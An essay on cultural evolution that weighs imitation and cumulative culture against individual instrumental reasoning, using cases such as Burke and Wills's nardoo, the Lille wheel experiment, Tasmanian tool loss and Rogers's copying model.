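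Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped near King William Island in 1846 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. All 129 men died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. He and his whole crew survived both winters. However, the expeditions also differed in other ways. Amundsen had only six companions to feed, while Franklin's crew may have been too large to live off the island even with Netsilik skills. Lead from their tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men.

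The Burke and Wills expedition is in some ways more instructive, because its members tried to copy the local people. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people had given them fish and cakes made from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers found the plant, ground the spore cases and ate large amounts, but kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King lived with the Yandruwandha until a search party found him. The usual explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the explorers left out preparation steps that made it safe. Scurvy and a general lack of food may also have contributed.

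The explorers had reasoned sensibly. They wanted food, saw people eating nardoo, and worked out how to make something like it. They went wrong because the harm was slow and had no obvious cause. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes a similar danger with bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by long soaking and toasting, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time.

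Suppose an hour in the stream removes the bitterness from the forager's root but leaves some of the poison. A forager who tries this, likes the taste and feels well the next day has good evidence that the customary all-night soak is a waste of time. But she would have done better to follow the custom without testing it.

*Cultural evolution* (2015) describes stranded explorers who couldn't find water, hunt or make fire in places where foragers had lived for centuries. But writers collect such stories because they ended badly. Alexander Selkirk, the model for Robinson Crusoe, lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years, though it had a mild climate and goats left by earlier sailors. The stories do show that individual ingenuity often isn't enough in a hard habitat, at least within a year or two, though it may be enough in an easy one.

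### Children and other apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Other tests involved social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding what someone was trying to do. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and both kinds of ape about a third.

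This suggests that young children are already unusually good at learning from others when their physical reasoning is still no better than a chimpanzee's. But the children had spent two and a half years hearing language, and the apes had to learn from humans rather than from other apes. Adults would also do far better than chimpanzees on the physical tests, so the study shows that the social difference appears earlier, not that human causal reasoning is ordinary.

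Boyd and colleagues also describe several experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some actions that do nothing. Children copy every step, even the visibly unnecessary ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those and so get the reward more efficiently. If instrumental intelligence means finding the shortest way to the reward, the chimpanzees show more of it. Copying every step wastes a little effort on a puzzle box, but it would have helped the explorers at Cooper Creek.

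### The wheel that got faster

A laboratory experiment in Lille tested whether a tool can improve without its makers understanding it. Participants from the city's universities adjusted a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes had a weight that they could slide in or out. The wheel is easier to set spinning when the weights are near the centre, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is offset in the right direction.

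In the first part of the experiment, 70 people formed 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two designs and their results. Participants earned more for faster wheels, both their own and the next person's. Afterwards, they answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

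| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the ten questions | 4.60 | 4.47 |

Four handovers closed about 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible wheel, which would have reached about 154 metres per hour, but understanding didn't improve.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who received a theory, only six received one that mentioned both the distance of the weights from the centre and the wheel's balance. People whose theory covered only one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

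The psychologist François Osiurak and others object that people improve tools through technical reasoning, a practical grasp of how objects behave that they may not be able to put into words. The ten questions could have missed some of it. The results offer some support for this objection, since participants tended to keep the wheel balanced or put extra weight where it would help the wheel start, rather than moving the weights at random. In 2021 Osiurak and colleagues published a partial replication in which people's understanding did increase as the wheel improved, so the original result may depend on the details of the task or the test.

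The design also does not show how much the handovers contributed, because nobody made all 25 attempts alone. One person with 25 attempts might have done as well as a chain of five people.

Even if the original result holds, it counts against Pinker's emphasis on causal models more than against instrumental rationality. Every participant had a clear goal, could measure the results, and had money at stake. Someone who keeps the faster of two wheels is choosing a suitable means to her goal, even if she does not know why it is faster.

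Inventions outside the laboratory often combine reasoning with luck. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters couldn't use them from kayaks, because a kayak veered off course as soon as the hunter stopped paddling to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a way to steady his kayak. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. The crucial improvement was accidental. Younger hunters copied him badly and, embarrassed by their crude work, hid the plates below the waterline, which turned out to steady the kayak. Others improved the design over the next 50 years.

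### Tools that disappeared

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites, but hardly any from the last 3,000 years or so. In 2004 Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain complicated skills.

In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, and a few are better. The change in average skill per generation is

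$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of people. With more people, there is a better chance that somebody will surpass the original. If α is seven times β, skill improves in a population of more than about 620 people and declines in a smaller one. A harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,600 people. An isolated population can therefore keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones, although its members are as intelligent as before.

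Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian tools suited Tasmanian conditions. If so, people may have given up fishing because they had better things to hunt, as a utility maximiser would. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that Henrich's model relies on doubtful assumptions, such as that learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. They also argued that population size doesn't reliably predict how complex hunter-gatherers' tools are. In support of Henrich, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, but they compared only ten societies.

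The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence, because they clearly had a use for what they lost. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years afterwards, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced these tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their population, which had been shrinking, then grew, though the end of the epidemic's effects may also have helped.

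According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks existed but couldn't work out how to make them. They had the goal and, unlike the forager with the root, were aware of the option. They adopted the tools quickly, which suggests that they had suitable materials too. They lacked the necessary knowledge, which nobody managed to rediscover in 40 years.

### When copying doesn't help

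In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that being able to copy does not necessarily benefit a species, even though it lets others acquire one individual's discovery with little effort.

Suppose that a working method of finding food is worth 10 units to a forager, and discovering one for herself costs 2, so a learner is left with 8. A copier pays nothing and uses the method of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment changes and makes all the old methods useless. A copier gets a working method if the environment hasn't changed and the person she copies was either a learner or a lucky copier. If *p* is the proportion of copiers and *q* is a copier's average chance of success, then

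$$q = 0.9\,[(1-p) + p\,q], \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}$$

| Proportion of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 8.71 | 8 | 8.18 |
| 50% | 8.18 | 8 | 8.09 |
| 56% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 6.43 | 8 | 6.74 |

The first copiers do better than learners, so natural selection favours copying. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be out of date. In this example, copying stops spreading when copiers make up 56 per cent of the population, because they then do no better than learners. The average payoff is then 8, the same as before anyone copied. Whatever numbers are used, the average returns to its original level if the two types coexist in equilibrium, because a learner's payoff doesn't depend on how many copiers there are and copiers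 must get the same.

Boyd and colleagues describe three changes to the model that let copying raise the average payoff. In one, individuals copy selectively. Suppose a forager finds a clear clue half the time. Learning reduces her payoff by 0.5 when she has a clear clue and by 3.5 when she doesn't, so the average reduction is still 2. If everyone learns when the clue is clear and copies when it isn't, half the population copies in each generation, and the average payoff is 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 8.18 = 8.84. Nobody can do better by switching, because copying despite a clear clue would give 8.18 instead of 9.5, and learning without one would give 6.5 instead of 8.18.

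Another change is to let methods improve. Making a decent bow slightly better is much easier than designing a good one from nothing. Suppose each forager can add one improvement to the method she inherits, and a change in the environment wipes out all earlier improvements. Without copying, everyone has one improvement. With copying, the average number *n* satisfies *n* = 1 + 0.9*n*, where 0.9 is the chance that the environment has not changed, so *n* is 10. Someone who copied without improving anything would have 9 on average, so she has a reason to add an improvement as long as it is worth more to her than the effort of making it.

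Finally, learners can compare teachers. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farthest can copy its thickness, its taper and the way his uncle plaits the sinew, although only the plaiting matters. If he adds a feature from another successful hunter's bow, the result may be better than any earlier bow, even though no one invented anything.

In all these versions, somebody still has to produce information worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* reports a model in which social learning becomes established only among agents of intermediate ability. Less capable agents don't give each other reliable cues, and more capable agents hardly need such cues. If that is right, people had to be fairly clever before copying each other was worthwhile, so individual intelligence and culture aren't simply competing explanations of human success.

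### Whether copying is itself instrumentally rational

A defender of the instrumental view can reply that copying is often the best way to achieve one's goals. Burke would have lived longer if he had copied the Yandruwandha exactly, so an ideal reasoner in his position would have done so. On this view, cumulative culture is just what rational agents produce when they learn from each other.

Rogers's model shows why this reply fails as an explanation. The first copier chooses well, since she gets 9 units instead of 8, and so does everyone else who copies before the proportion of copiers reaches 56 per cent. Yet the population ends up no better off. So copying can be instrumentally rational for each copier without explaining the group's success.

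The reply is stronger when people copy selectively. Someone deciding whether to trust a clue or follow the neighbours is choosing between sources of information, like the forager choosing between recalling last season's harvest and setting off at once. The higher average comes partly from choosing well. The children who copied useless steps may also have had a good policy. If an extra step takes 0.1 units of effort, and leaving it out has a 1 in 20 chance of losing 10 units, copying it saves 0.4 units on average.

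But while these calculations show that a maximiser would copy, they don't show that people copy because they calculate. In Boyd and colleagues' models, natural selection sets how readily people trust their own evidence, and nobody has to compare expected utilities. Most of the gain from accumulation also comes from what earlier generations left behind. A forager born into a group with ten improvements to its methods will do far better than an equally rational forager born into a group with one.

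Griffiths offers a version of the reply that takes this into account. A person has less than a million hours to learn, and can't transfer what is in her brain directly to anyone else's. Griffiths regards culture as a way round such limits, so he suggests studying a society as computer scientists study a problem divided among many processors, by asking which procedures would solve it well. This may be a good theory of culture, and it keeps the idea of making the best use of limited resources. But a group can carry out a good procedure that none of its members planned or noticed, and what the group optimises may be something no member wants. The theory therefore no longer explains success by saying that people choose suitable means to their ends.

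### Müller's answer

Müller attributes human success to normative metacognition, or reflection on one's goals, but his slides offer no evidence for this. He also lists widening the frame and defining problems, and there is a better case for these. For instance, other hunters had accepted that guns were useless in kayaks, but Reimer treated this as a problem to solve while keeping the same goal of catching seals.

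If reflection on goals explains human success, we might expect to find it behind the norms and institutions that let large numbers of people cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described one such norm in the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 helped protect the shared pasture. Nobody could send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. This is a good example of instrumental reasoning, because the villagers already wanted grass for their cows and needed a way to stop each other from taking too much.

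Other norms work even though nobody seems to know why. On some Fijian islands, taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain sea creatures, including the species most likely to poison them. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the taboos but explain them differently. The women seem to have learned the taboos from respected members of the community without working out their purpose.

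Even people's desires can change without reflection. Chilli peppers cause pain, and infants avoid them, but many people learn to enjoy them by watching others do so. Boyd and colleagues suggest that eating chillies protected people in the Americas from germs in meat. That benefit is doubtful, since Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed thousands of recipes from around the world and found little evidence, in 2021, that people use spices to defend against infection. But even if chillies offer no such protection, people can still come to like them without asking whether they should.

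*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces cumulative culture to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who share work, live with many unrelated people and often move between camps. Ideas can therefore spread by many routes. This way of life depends on people tolerating and helping those outside their families. Pinker attributes this cooperation to emotions such as gratitude, guilt and trust, which people can feel without reflecting on their goals.

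In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) come a little closer to Müller's view. They count self-awareness among the ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, along with language, invention, complex inference and a body. But they think many other animals have all of these except complex language. If so, self-awareness may be necessary for a symphony or a scientific theory, but it doesn't explain why only humans produce them.

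The best evidence for Müller may come from modern institutions. Pinker points out that people left to themselves tend to favour relatives and friends and defer to authority. Science needs different habits, so the head of a university department can demand a larger office but cannot demand that colleagues accept her theories. People had to develop and defend such rules against their own inclinations, and some of them presumably asked whether loyalty or truth should come first. But a person who already wants the truth can support open criticism just as a means of finding it. These institutions also came far too late to explain how people spread across the world.

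Reflection might have helped the Polar Inuit. If someone had questioned the custom of burying a dead man's kayak with him, the survivors might have had one to copy. But nobody seems to have done so, at least successfully, and too much questioning can also be dangerous. A person who questions a long and tedious way of preparing manioc, and abandons it, may poison her family.

There is therefore good evidence that norms contribute to human success, but only weak evidence that people arrived at those norms by reflecting on their final goals. Stronger evidence would have to distinguish such reflection from the search for better means and from simple imitation. For example, a study could compare how neighbouring groups with similar tools and resources fared when only one had a tradition of debating its aims. That would be hard to do for the periods that matter most, because debates held 40,000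 years ago left no trace.

### How long the success will last

Klotz questions whether humans have been successful by the standards of evolution. He argues that people judge success by things they happen to be good at, such as technology and control over their surroundings. He prefers to measure it by how long a lineage survives, since this doesn't favour clever species. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

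Klotz uses "general intelligence" to mean flexible thinking across many kinds of problem, and he finds little sign that it helps a lineage survive a catastrophe. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. The survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Klotz also cites research that found mammals with larger brains have a higher risk of extinction, apparently because they have long pregnancies and small litters. Birds with larger brains have lower death rates, so a trait may help individuals while making their species more vulnerable.

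His most serious argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that uses it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, but only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Engineered pandemics are another danger.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair, however, because they are a group of related species, most of them extinct. If we count their ancestors and relatives, we should also count ours, and vertebrates are older than horseshoe crabs. We can't learn much about human intelligence from the mass extinctions either, since no species like us was alive then, and Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to prevent one. Intelligence also may not be the only trait that leads a species to endanger itself. Klotz praises cyanobacteria for lasting billions of years, but some geologists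 think the oxygen they released set off an ice age that covered most of the planet and nearly ended life.

Klotz claims only that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and that seems right. His argument changes what we count as success, but not the explanation of how people reached the Arctic. It might also suggest a different role for normative metacognition, which is that people will need it to survive their own inventions. But almost nobody wants a nuclear war, so to prevent one, governments need ways of trusting each other to keep agreements more than they need new final goals.
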